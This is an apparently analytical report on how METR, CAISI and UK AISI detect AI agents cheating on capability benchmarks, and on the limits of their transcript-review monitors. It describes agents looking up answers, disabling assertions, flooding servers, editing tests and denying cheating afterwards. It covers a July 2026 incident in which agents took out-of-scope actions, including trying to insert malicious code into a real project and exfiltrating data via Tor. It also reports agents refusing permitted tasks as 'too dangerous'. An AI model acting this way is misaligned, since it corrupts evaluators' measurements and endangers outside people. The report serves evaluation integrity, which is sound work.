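GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, seems to have had a milder version of the problem. METR added it to its public chart on April 10, 2026. An AI-generated news item by Smith reported a horizon of about 5.7 hours with hacks counted as failures, and said the model had reached a higher score by gaming the evaluation. This evidence is weak because the item relies on an unnamed observer and describes the horizon as the time a model can work on its own, a misreading that METR's page corrects.

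METR says it publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. As of early September 2026, the latest addition to its log was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from May, and the log did not include Sol.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new assessment includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored and found useless. Human grading leaves no grading program that an agent could exploit, but outsiders then have to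 rely on the staff's judgment.

### Repairs to a third of the old tasks

Between the Codex-Max and Sol evaluations, METR revised its task suite. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, came out in January 2026 and has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long people take, and 13 both. METR said the tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack, or had errors in their scoring.

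METR had removed or redefined 55 of its original 170 tasks, or about a third. By then it had published horizons for 33 models using the old suite. METR deserves credit for publishing the numbers, but it did not break them down by type of fault, so readers can't tell how many tasks had let agents pass falsely and how many had rejected correct work.

The horizons changed as well. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and o3's rose from 94 to 121. Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320. The horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these changes mainly to the change of suite, which includes the 73 new tasks, and to random noise between runs, so they don't show the size of the errors in the old suite. It attributes a smaller part to new software for running the tasks.

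METR tested the effect of the software separately by running the old tasks on both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes on the old system to 164 on the new one, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell slightly, from 289 to 270. Because results varied this much on identical tasks, an increase of 11% is weak evidence about the effect of the repairs. METR would have had to run the repaired versions of the old tasks without the new ones to isolate that effect, and it reported no such comparison.

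METR's estimate of how long horizons take to double also fell, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, which narrowed the confidence intervals. But METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

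### What outsiders can find in the public data

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, so others can recalculate the horizons. According to METR, the statements and solutions are also public for 1 of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks, together about 15% of the suite.

Outsiders can find errors in the analysis most easily, because doing so requires no access to the tasks. METR corrected one such error on March 3, 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, a common statistical technique called regularization. The penalty made every agent's curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the strongest models' horizons. Removing its effect lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's account of the correction does not say who noticed the mistake, so it doesn't show whether publishing the code helped.

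Outsiders have used the code and data to test METR's choices. *How to game the METR plot* suggested that METR's choice of curve guaranteed the exponential trend. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied with a different curve that gave the same trend, and other readers ran their own versions. The critic came to think that the choice of curve did not matter much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks, so raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

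Public data can also expose doubtful task lengths. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version. Nobody had completed the task under METR's timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported a longer time. The contributor vouched for the tester's honesty but objected to the incentive. However, leaving out all tasks with estimated lengths made almost no difference to the overall trend.

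Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also criticized the measured times. He argued that METR had about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people in its staff's professional networks, and paid them by the hour. He also cited METR's own finding that engineers familiar with a codebase were 5 to 18 times faster on its problems than the people METR had hired. METR did not comment before his article appeared, but it has conceded part of the argument elsewhere. On its public page, it says the times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. It also calculated that errors in task lengths might justify cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though with great uncertainty. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stood by its core results but agreed that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

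It is harder for outsiders to determine whether models have seen the tasks. Witkin matched METR's data against its list of task families and identified 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the original study. Eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were public without their solutions. He concluded that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks might have leaked into training data in some form. METR's figure of 15% is much lower, partly because it describes the newer suite and apparently also because it counts only tasks with public solutions.

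METR tested for leakage by recalculating the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, in either direction, which is some evidence against Witkin's fear that memorized solutions explain the results. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, where it passed every run of one task that its predecessor had never passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that Opus 4.6 is good at optimization problems, which is what RE-Bench contains. Since every RE-Bench task is public, removing the public tasks also removes the optimization problems, so the recalculation can't show whether memorization or skill at optimization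 produced the higher scores.

The HCAST contributor, an outsider, had tried something similar a year earlier, recalculating METR's trend using only private HCAST tasks. This moved the projected date for models to manage month-long tasks to mid-2039. The public data allowed METR to correct the analysis. METR's Megan Kinniment replied that the filter had probably removed the easiest tasks, including all those under a minute, and left too little data on older models. Restoring the short tasks moved the date back to mid-2030, and the contributor corrected the post. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, pointed out that only 32 of the longer tasks were fully private, too few for a precise trend.

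*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which might have biased the results. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data and asked METR for the data needed to check it.

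Faults inside a private task are the hardest for outsiders to find. *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity exercises, and the paper suggested that Anthropic had been cautious about training its model in cybersecurity. The tasks may also have been unusually hard for their length, or some of their graders may have been broken. Any of these explanations would produce the same failures in the public data. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the transcripts, which is how METR's staff found the seven faulty tasks in the Codex-Max evaluation.

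## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: an AI reviewer checked by people

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched for reward hacks in the transcripts of evaluations it had already run. METR, by contrast, looks for them before it publishes a model's time horizon. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the Biden administration set up CAISI as the AI Safety Institute and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI tests models' general skills and their dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and it also evaluates leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with AI developers, including some of unreleased models.

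In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI has continued to publish advice on methods. In November it asked for comments on a draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which calls the center CAISSI.

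CAISI had good reason to search its old transcripts, because others had already caught agents cheating. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* lists the cases. METR had seen agents modify tests and scoring code. Scale AI, another evaluator, had caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Users of SWE-bench Verified had discovered the fault in the version history. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had altered benchmark tasks so that models could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated on most of them. CAISI could use these reports to decide what to look for in its own tasks, including the private ones.

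CAISI built an AI reviewer because it is a small organization and had run too many evaluations for people to read every transcript. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

### How the reviewer works

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a reviewer made up of three language models that read the same transcript. Each model also receives the run's original score, information about the intended solution, and a list of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with a category for anything else. For every suspected case, each model returns a category, a justification, the numbers of the relevant messages, and its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. An extra label marks cheating that led directly to a pass. CAISI averages the three confidence scores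 and includes only cases with an average of 5 or more in its published results.

Averaging makes the result less dependent on one model's mistakes. But if a model that reports nothing counts as zero, a case that only one of the three models flags can average no more than 3.3, however confident that model is. A hack that two of the models miss would then drop out of the results.

CAISI made the first versions of its AI reviewer deliberately over-sensitive. One simple rule flagged every internet search, and another flagged every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff repeatedly read the flagged runs and refined the instructions. Starting this way makes sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will probably never see a kind of cheating that the reviewer doesn't flag. Staff also saved their judgments to test later versions against. When the models disagreed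 about a run, staff looked for an unclear rule and rewrote it.

Neither simple rule is enough by itself. In the invoice example, the reviewer would flag an agent that repaired the rounding honestly but in an unexpected way. It would not flag the agent that copied the maintainers' fix from the version history, because that solution would match the expected one exactly and the agent wouldn't have searched the internet. To catch that agent, the reviewer needs a rule about where the agent found the solution.

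The early reviewers often could not tell from a transcript whether the agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score too. They also raised false alarms on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the agent must find a secret string called the flag. Designers hide flags in many ways, and a legitimate way of finding one can look like a leak. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewer became significantly more reliable when it had the intended solutions, though it gives no figures. The owner of a private task can provide those solutions, which is an advantage over an outsider who has only the transcript.

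The models also did best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore, which CAISI wrote separately for each benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, an agent may need to install a software package to run the code, but an agent that installs a newer version of the library it is repairing, in order to read the fix, is cheating. Both involve the same kind of command, so a general instruction to look for cheating doesn't specify which installations the reviewer should flag.

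### What CAISI found

Hamin and Edelman published the results for CAISI in December 2025. People had checked every successful case.

| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Tasks | Cases found | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up the answer online | 40 | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 498 | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fitted its code to the tests | 498 | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
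| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Caused the required effect without the intended vulnerability | 15 | Several models, on several tasks | 4.8% |

Cybench takes its challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors often publish walkthroughs of their solutions afterwards. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded one, searched it for the letters that begin a flag, and submitted the flag it found. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded the current version of the function it was supposed to fix.

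The o4-mini cases are closer to the invoice agent's lookup table. In one, a bug caused the failure of an assertion, a check that stops a program when something is wrong. The bug report suggested removing the duplicate entries that triggered the check, but o4-mini disabled the check instead, so the tests passed with the duplicates still in place.

The SWE-bench percentages combine the runs of five models. Each model tried the 498 tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs, and five cases is 0.2% of that total. But all five came from o4-mini, so its own rate was 1.0%. Even the rates for single models are uncertain with so few cases. CAISI found no run in which GPT-5 had read newer code on SWE-bench Verified. By the $3/n$ rule, this is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%, which is higher than the 0.4% CAISI found for o3. CAISI warns against treating its counts as absolute claims about any model.

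### Faults in a partly private benchmark

The CVE-Bench result is the most relevant to private tasks. In this benchmark, an agent attacks a server whose software has a known vulnerability, listed by number in the public CVE catalogue. The agent must use that vulnerability to produce a particular effect, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. The grader repeatedly checks whether the effect has occurred, but not how the agent caused it.

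In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an infinite loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The grader passed the run, although GPT-4o had not used the vulnerability. Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini and o1 also got around the intended vulnerability on some tasks, and several models found the same loopholes.

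With only 15 tasks, a few such loopholes can greatly change a score. A model that would otherwise fail three tasks would gain 20 percentage points by exploiting a loophole in each one on every run. The 4.8% is a share of all runs, not just passes. If models passed 20% of all runs, nearly a quarter of those passes would be false.

CAISI's version of CVE-Bench combines some of the public tasks with private ones. CAISI doesn't say which of the faulty tasks were private, so outsiders might have been able to find some of the loopholes. They couldn't have found and reported any in the private tasks, because they couldn't run those tasks and notice a weak model repeatedly passing one.

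The benchmark's developers did this with a public task. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes a fairly complex task that an agent based on GPT-4o solved repeatedly. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but it was contacting the server itself. The developers blocked that route. They also repaired nine tasks in which the agent had to extract data by making the database pause. The old grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass with a query that contained the command but never ran it. The developers' two main repairs lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

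A reviewer that looks only for cheating could miss the fault in the pause tasks, because the agent may have believed its attack worked. The developers' post lists no repair for the flooding attack CAISI found. Each group seems to have found faults that the other did not report, which suggests that one group's review isn't enough even for a small benchmark. CAISI planned to adopt the developers' repairs, but only CAISI could look for similar faults in its private tasks.

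### Many attempts, few successes

Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On Cybench, all 14 models in one analysis tried at least once to guess a flag from the wording of the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses succeeded. On CVE-Bench, at least seven models edited their local copy of the server's source code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real server. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, but the scoring system restores those files before it runs them.

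The rate of false passes is low partly because the defenses block some attempts to cheat, so an evaluator who counted only false passes would underestimate how often the models try. On a private coding benchmark, the same behavior could produce false passes if the evaluator forgot to restore the test files. However, the counts of attempts are less certain than the counts of successes, because CAISI reports human checks only for the successes.

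### What the reviewer may have missed

CAISI calls its percentages lower bounds because the AI reviewer may have missed some cases. It did not publish the reviewer's error rate or say how many unflagged transcripts, if any, people read.

The missing error rate matters most for the 4.8% figure. If the reviewer caught 87% of the false passes, the share METR's best AI reviewer achieved on MALT, the true figure would be about 5.5%. If it caught 20%, as in *Catching One in Five*, the true figure would be 24%. CAISI wrote detailed instructions for each benchmark and supplied the solutions, so its reviewer probably caught much more than 20%, but CAISI did not publish the evidence needed to check this.

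The samples are also uneven. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, so different benchmarks cover different models, and some models had more runs than others on Cybench and CVE-Bench. A model with ten runs per task has ten times as many chances to appear in the results as one with a single run. The study is good evidence that particular loopholes existed and that particular models used them, but a poor basis for ranking models by how much they cheat.

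### Rewriting the rules

CAISI also learned from the search that some of its own instructions were flawed. Under the old CVE-Bench rule, agents could use only the information, files and machines provided, and were told they would fail if they looked up exploits or further details of the vulnerability. This was too strict, because human security researchers often download a program's source code to study it, which CAISI considered reasonable. The instructions were also incomplete, because they did not require agents to use the named vulnerability. GPT-4o's flooding of the server was therefore an unintended solution, but it broke no stated rule on that point.

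The new rule allows agents to download and inspect the source code but not to look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability. Under a second new rule, agents must exploit the named vulnerability, and an attempt that causes the effect some other way, such as by a generic attack that overwhelms the server, counts as a failure.

The AI reviewer raised fewer false alarms with the new instructions, as one would expect, since a reviewer can compare an action with a clear rule but has to guess at an unstated one. Agents may still disobey the instructions. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. The original CVE-Bench grader would still pass an agent that flooded the server, so somebody has to read the transcript to enforce the new rule.

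CAISI suggests two ways to do that. If violations are rare, staff can find the affected runs afterwards and discard them. If violations are common, an AI judge can be added to the grader to fail those runs automatically. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that discarding runs and failing them can give very different scores. The difference is small when cheating is rare. If an agent honestly passes 20% of its runs and cheats in 4.8%, its score is 20% when the cheating runs count as failures and 21% when staff discard them.

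Other repairs changed what agents could reach. On Cybench, agents found a flag in a configuration file that someone had left accessible. An evaluator can close this kind of leak by deleting or changing the file. CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline. In its cybersecurity evaluations, it chose to allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents had good reasons to go online, such as reading software documentation or using a database of factored numbers for cryptography problems. A complete ban would have blocked the cheating but might also have made capable agents look weaker.

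CAISI read transcripts that other evaluators had posted and learned from them that its internet access on SWE-bench Verified was unusual. It recommends that evaluators who cannot share transcripts at least describe their settings and how they reviewed the runs.

### A shared method and a shared tool

CAISI shared what it had learned in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, an April 2026 guide it wrote with UK AISI, METR and others. The guide uses Inspect Scout, an open-source program for searching transcripts that UK AISI built with the software group Meridian Labs. CAISI helped shape the program's features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. METR's own evaluation platform now supports Inspect Scout, according to METR's documentation, *Running Scans*.

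Scout runs scanners, which are functions that take part of a transcript and return a result. A scanner can be a keyword search or an AI reviewer with detailed instructions. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives three examples of ready-made scanners, which look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to unavailable tools. None of the three looks for reward hacking. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* includes a one-question reward-hacking scanner as an illustration, but warns that the scanner's prompt is not a good one. An organization that adopts Scout therefore still has to write and test instructions for its own tasks, as CAISI did.

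The seven steps are to state the purpose of the analysis, collect the transcripts in a database, explore them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate them on Cybench, where a model had scored unexpectedly low. They read some of the low-scoring runs and found that the agent had refused to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A refusal lowers the score even if the agent could have solved the task.

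The center first looked for refusals by searching transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few but missed many others, because models word their refusals in different ways. The center then built an AI scanner that sorted transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. At first the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so the center clarified the scanner's role in its instructions.

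To validate the scanner, a researcher labeled 400 transcripts by hand using the same four categories. The scanner's label matched the researcher's in 99.0% of them. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged), and its maximum is 1.

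These impressive figures do not show how well a scanner would find cheating. Most refusals are easy to recognize, and the guide says one person did the labeling because the classification is relatively objective. The researchers also changed the definition of an indirect refusal after looking at the validation results, then tested the scanner on the same set again. A fresh set would have been a fairer test. Some details of the example are also inconsistent. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, and it describes the validation set as a quarter of the data, although 400 is nearly a third of the 1,247 transcripts in the database.

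### Validating a scanner for rare faults

A scanner for cheating is harder to validate because cheating is rare. Scout's summary reports balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity (the share of honest runs that the scanner leaves unflagged). This is better than ordinary accuracy when cheating is rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain cheating, a scanner that flags nothing is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

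Balanced accuracy can still give too favorable an impression. Suppose a scanner flags nine of the ten hacks and 50 of the 990 honest runs. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{9}{10} + \frac{940}{990}\right) \approx 0.92, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{9}{59} \approx 0.15$$

About 85% of the scanner's flags are false alarms. That is acceptable if people read all 59 flags, as CAISI's staff read the successes they reported, but it would be a serious problem if the scanner changed grades automatically.

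The tenth hack is among the 941 unflagged runs. The guide advises researchers to check a sample of unflagged runs for this reason, but a person who read 100 of them at random would have only an 11% chance of finding it. Measuring recall this way therefore requires reading many runs. The guide suggests first running a broader scanner, such as one that flags all internet use, and then hand-labeling the runs it flags. This gives the researchers more examples to test against, but, as with MALT, only of the kinds the broader scanner can detect.

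Dubois and colleagues also recommend asking scanners to cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. Researchers should validate a scanner again whenever they change its model. A later study, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), supports this advice. It compared several scanners with human grades and found that the scanners generally agreed with people, but their performance varied widely between models and types of fault. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scanner for tool failures could hardly distinguish faulty runs from sound ones. If an organization reported only that it had used an AI reviewer, outsiders could not tell how well that reviewer detects faults.

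The guide leaves open how large a validation set should be, how much a scanner's results vary when it reads the same transcript twice, and how quickly the scanner becomes less reliable as transcripts get longer. Length is a growing problem as agents work for longer. *Transect* (2026), a tool that builds on Scout, turns a long transcript into a summary of the agent's activities, with links to the original messages so a person can check each part.

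## The UK AI Security Institute: manual review and an automated monitor

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was analysing transcripts of its private tasks before it helped write that guide. In 2025 it examined 6,390 transcripts to check whether its pass rates reflected what the models could do. In July 2026 it published a study of cheating, and within days one of its evaluations went wrong, which tested its review process.

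### What the failed runs contained

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025) covers nine models from two unnamed developers. Each model attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The agents had a command line, Python, two programs for analysing compiled code, and a tool for submitting the flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window, or used 2.5 million tokens. The newest models from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

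Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then compared the lengths of all the transcripts and the types of messages in them, and searched for particular faults with keywords and an AI reviewer. The comparison of lengths exposed the most serious fault. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which the study calls B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, which had no limit on guesses, so it could keep refusing for hundreds of messages. It called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

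The grader scored these runs the same as honest attempts that failed. The effect on B4's result depends on how the refusals were spread over the tasks, because UK AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Over ten attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If it refuses 30% of its attempts at random, its chance per attempt falls to 14%, but its chance of solving the task at least once is still 78%. If it instead refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it solves none of those tasks.

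B4's refusals probably clustered on certain tasks. UK AISI looked closely at ten tasks that no model had solved, and B4 hardly used the command line or Python on seven of them. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had not attempted.

Other models had faults that were harder to see. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts, and an outright refusal in 10%. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold relied on a tool call every turn. On the ten unsolved tasks, these three models spent 20–60% of their messages declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or giving the user instructions. Two models from the other developer hardly used their reasoning mode, though UK AISI had set it to high. These are signs of weak elicitation, meaning the evaluator had not got the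 model to perform at its best.

UK AISI reported the faults but no corrected pass rates, and said it was unclear whether the models would have solved more tasks without the faults. It urged evaluators to look for evidence against their own results, check those results by several methods, and publish what the checks found.

The AI reviewer, GPT-4.1, read one message at a time and reported whether it contained a particular statement, such as a refusal. UK AISI had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but single messages produced more reliable results. Checking for one statement across 90 long, failed transcripts cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would have cost up to about £2,100 per statement.

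This reviewer read only the models' commentary, not their commands or private reasoning. UK AISI found that the two newest models, A4 and B5, hardly ever triggered it. This is weak evidence about B5, because more than three quarters of its commentary messages were empty. The keyword search had already found refusals in a tenth of B5's transcripts. Staff checked the reviewer's answers only by looking at some examples, and acknowledged that a statistical test would have been better.

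AISI's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, is less accurate than the full study. It describes one agent that refused in 10% of its attempts and another that triggered the policy detector in 30%, but in the full study both figures are for B5. It also leaves out B4's much more serious refusals.

The study mostly examined failures, but staff also checked for transcripts with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or broken grading. They found none. This check would not have caught an agent that spent fifty messages finding the flag by forbidden means.

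### Cheating attempts by five models

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on July 21, 2026, looks for cheating, which it defines as an action that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its explicit rules, and that pursues the goal through a shortcut or unintended solution that the task was not meant to permit, or should not permit. An action can count as cheating even if it fails or involves no intent to deceive.

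An AI reviewer, which UK AISI calls a monitor, read each run's reasoning and actions. It labelled individual actions as well as whole runs. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had identified by hand.

UK AISI presents the rates in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reproduces the chart and gives the figures, including 67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The other percentages also fit 475 runs per model, so the counts below are based on that total.

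| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Implied count out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of two to three percentage points from random variation alone. The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. Repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so the real margins are probably wider.

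The rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, and UK AISI thinks it depends largely on how a developer trains its models. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. They sometimes combined several methods in one run. A reviewer told to look for only one of these methods would miss many attempts.

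UK AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. This is right only if false alarms don't outnumber missed cases. Suppose 10% of runs involve cheating, and the monitor catches 80% of those but also flags 3% of honest runs. The reported rate would be 8% plus 2.7%, or 10.7%, which is higher than the true rate of 10%.

UK AISI worked to reduce false alarms but did not publish how many remained or say that people confirmed each flagged run. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, people confirmed only 14 of 27 flags. If the same proportion held here, GPT-5.4's rate would fall from 14.1% to about 7%. UK AISI revised its monitor several times, so it was probably more precise than that.

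The monitor may also have missed more cheating by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 than by the other three models. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of those two, so the monitor had less evidence about them. If it did miss more of their cheating, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is larger than the chart shows.

### The assurance about published scores

An attempt to cheat doesn't necessarily affect a score. UK AISI says that for all its published capability evaluations, "we manually review transcripts" to make sure cheating has not inflated its estimates. It adds that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports.

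Staff can't know about cheating that they failed to detect, so they could honestly make the second statement even if their review had missed a dozen cases. Readers do learn from it that the institute has not later discovered a missed case in its published results. That would be stronger evidence that the review caught every case if other people were also looking, as they were when users of SWE-bench Verified found agents reading later fixes. Nobody outside UK AISI can run most of its tasks, so a missed case is unlikely to be found unless its own staff look again.

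The first statement is more informative, but it leaves open how much staff read. The five models' runs come to 2,375 transcripts. If they averaged 10,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take almost 1,600 hours, so staff probably did not read every one in full. Reading every successful run would be more practical. In the 2025 study, the transcripts with fewer than 100 messages were mostly successes, and cheating could have inflated a score only in successful runs. Readers of the published results cannot tell whether UK AISI read all the successful runs, a random sample, or only the runs that the monitor had flagged.

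A person who reads every pass could still miss some false ones. If an evaluation contains ten false passes and the reader has a 90% chance of recognizing each, the chance of catching all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. If the reader has a 99% chance of recognizing each, it is 90%. UK AISI has not published how often its staff recognize false passes, although it could estimate this by mixing known cases of cheating into the transcripts they read.

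UK AISI also has not reported whether two people reading the same transcript would reach the same verdict. Its definition of cheating depends on the scope of the task, which can be a matter of judgment in a hacking exercise, where the model is supposed to break into things. When UK AISI questioned models about actions it had classed as cheating, the models often described those actions as allowed, and UK AISI accepts that some models may have genuinely misunderstood. If a rule is unclear enough to mislead a model, two reviewers may also interpret it differently.

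UK AISI does not state in its study whether it counts a run with detected cheating as a failure or discards it. This choice greatly changed METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is also somewhat unclear how far the evidence extends. The study's page claims that UK AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations, but the institute's blog index limits the claim to cyber evaluations, the only kind the study analyses. The assurance of manual review also covers UK AISI's chemical and biological evaluations, but the study gives no cheating rates for them.

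In 2025, UK AISI advised reporting the results of integrity checks and expecting others to do the same. Its own assurance falls short of that standard. It has good reasons to keep its cyber tasks secret, but it could publish, without revealing anything about the tasks, how many transcripts people read, how they chose those transcripts, and how many grades they changed.

UK AISI says that checking for cheating slows down its evaluations, and that evaluators could have too little time to do it if developers release new models faster.

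### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

UK AISI also tried simply asking the agent afterwards whether it had done anything forbidden. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Reading a model's private reasoning was also an unreliable way to detect cheating. Based on the study's charts, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. The model itself determines how much to reason before each action, if at all, so the missing text is not evidence that it was hiding something. GPT-5.6 Sol did produce reasoning, but 40% of the time that reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorized action.

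In several cases, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Such passages make cheating easy to spot, but a reviewer who searches only for them will find an unrepresentative sample of it. Reviewers have to rely mainly on the commands the model ran, as METR's tests on MALT also suggested.

### The incident of July 2026 as a test of review

Four days after UK AISI published the study, agents in one of its cyber evaluations began to act against real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the evaluation, which compared an existing cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs in total. UK AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure their full abilities.

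Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI first learned of the problem from security monitoring, not from reading transcripts. On the morning of July 28, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began examining the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading.

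After the alert, transcript review quickly identified what the agent had done and found related actions in other runs. But the agents had been acting out of scope for up to three days before anyone looked. This delay is consistent with UK AISI's assurance, which concerns published results, and staff might well have found the actions before publishing. However, a review designed to keep scores valid may happen too late to protect people from the agents' actions. The discovery also depended partly on luck, because an agent that had not used Tor might not have triggered the alert.

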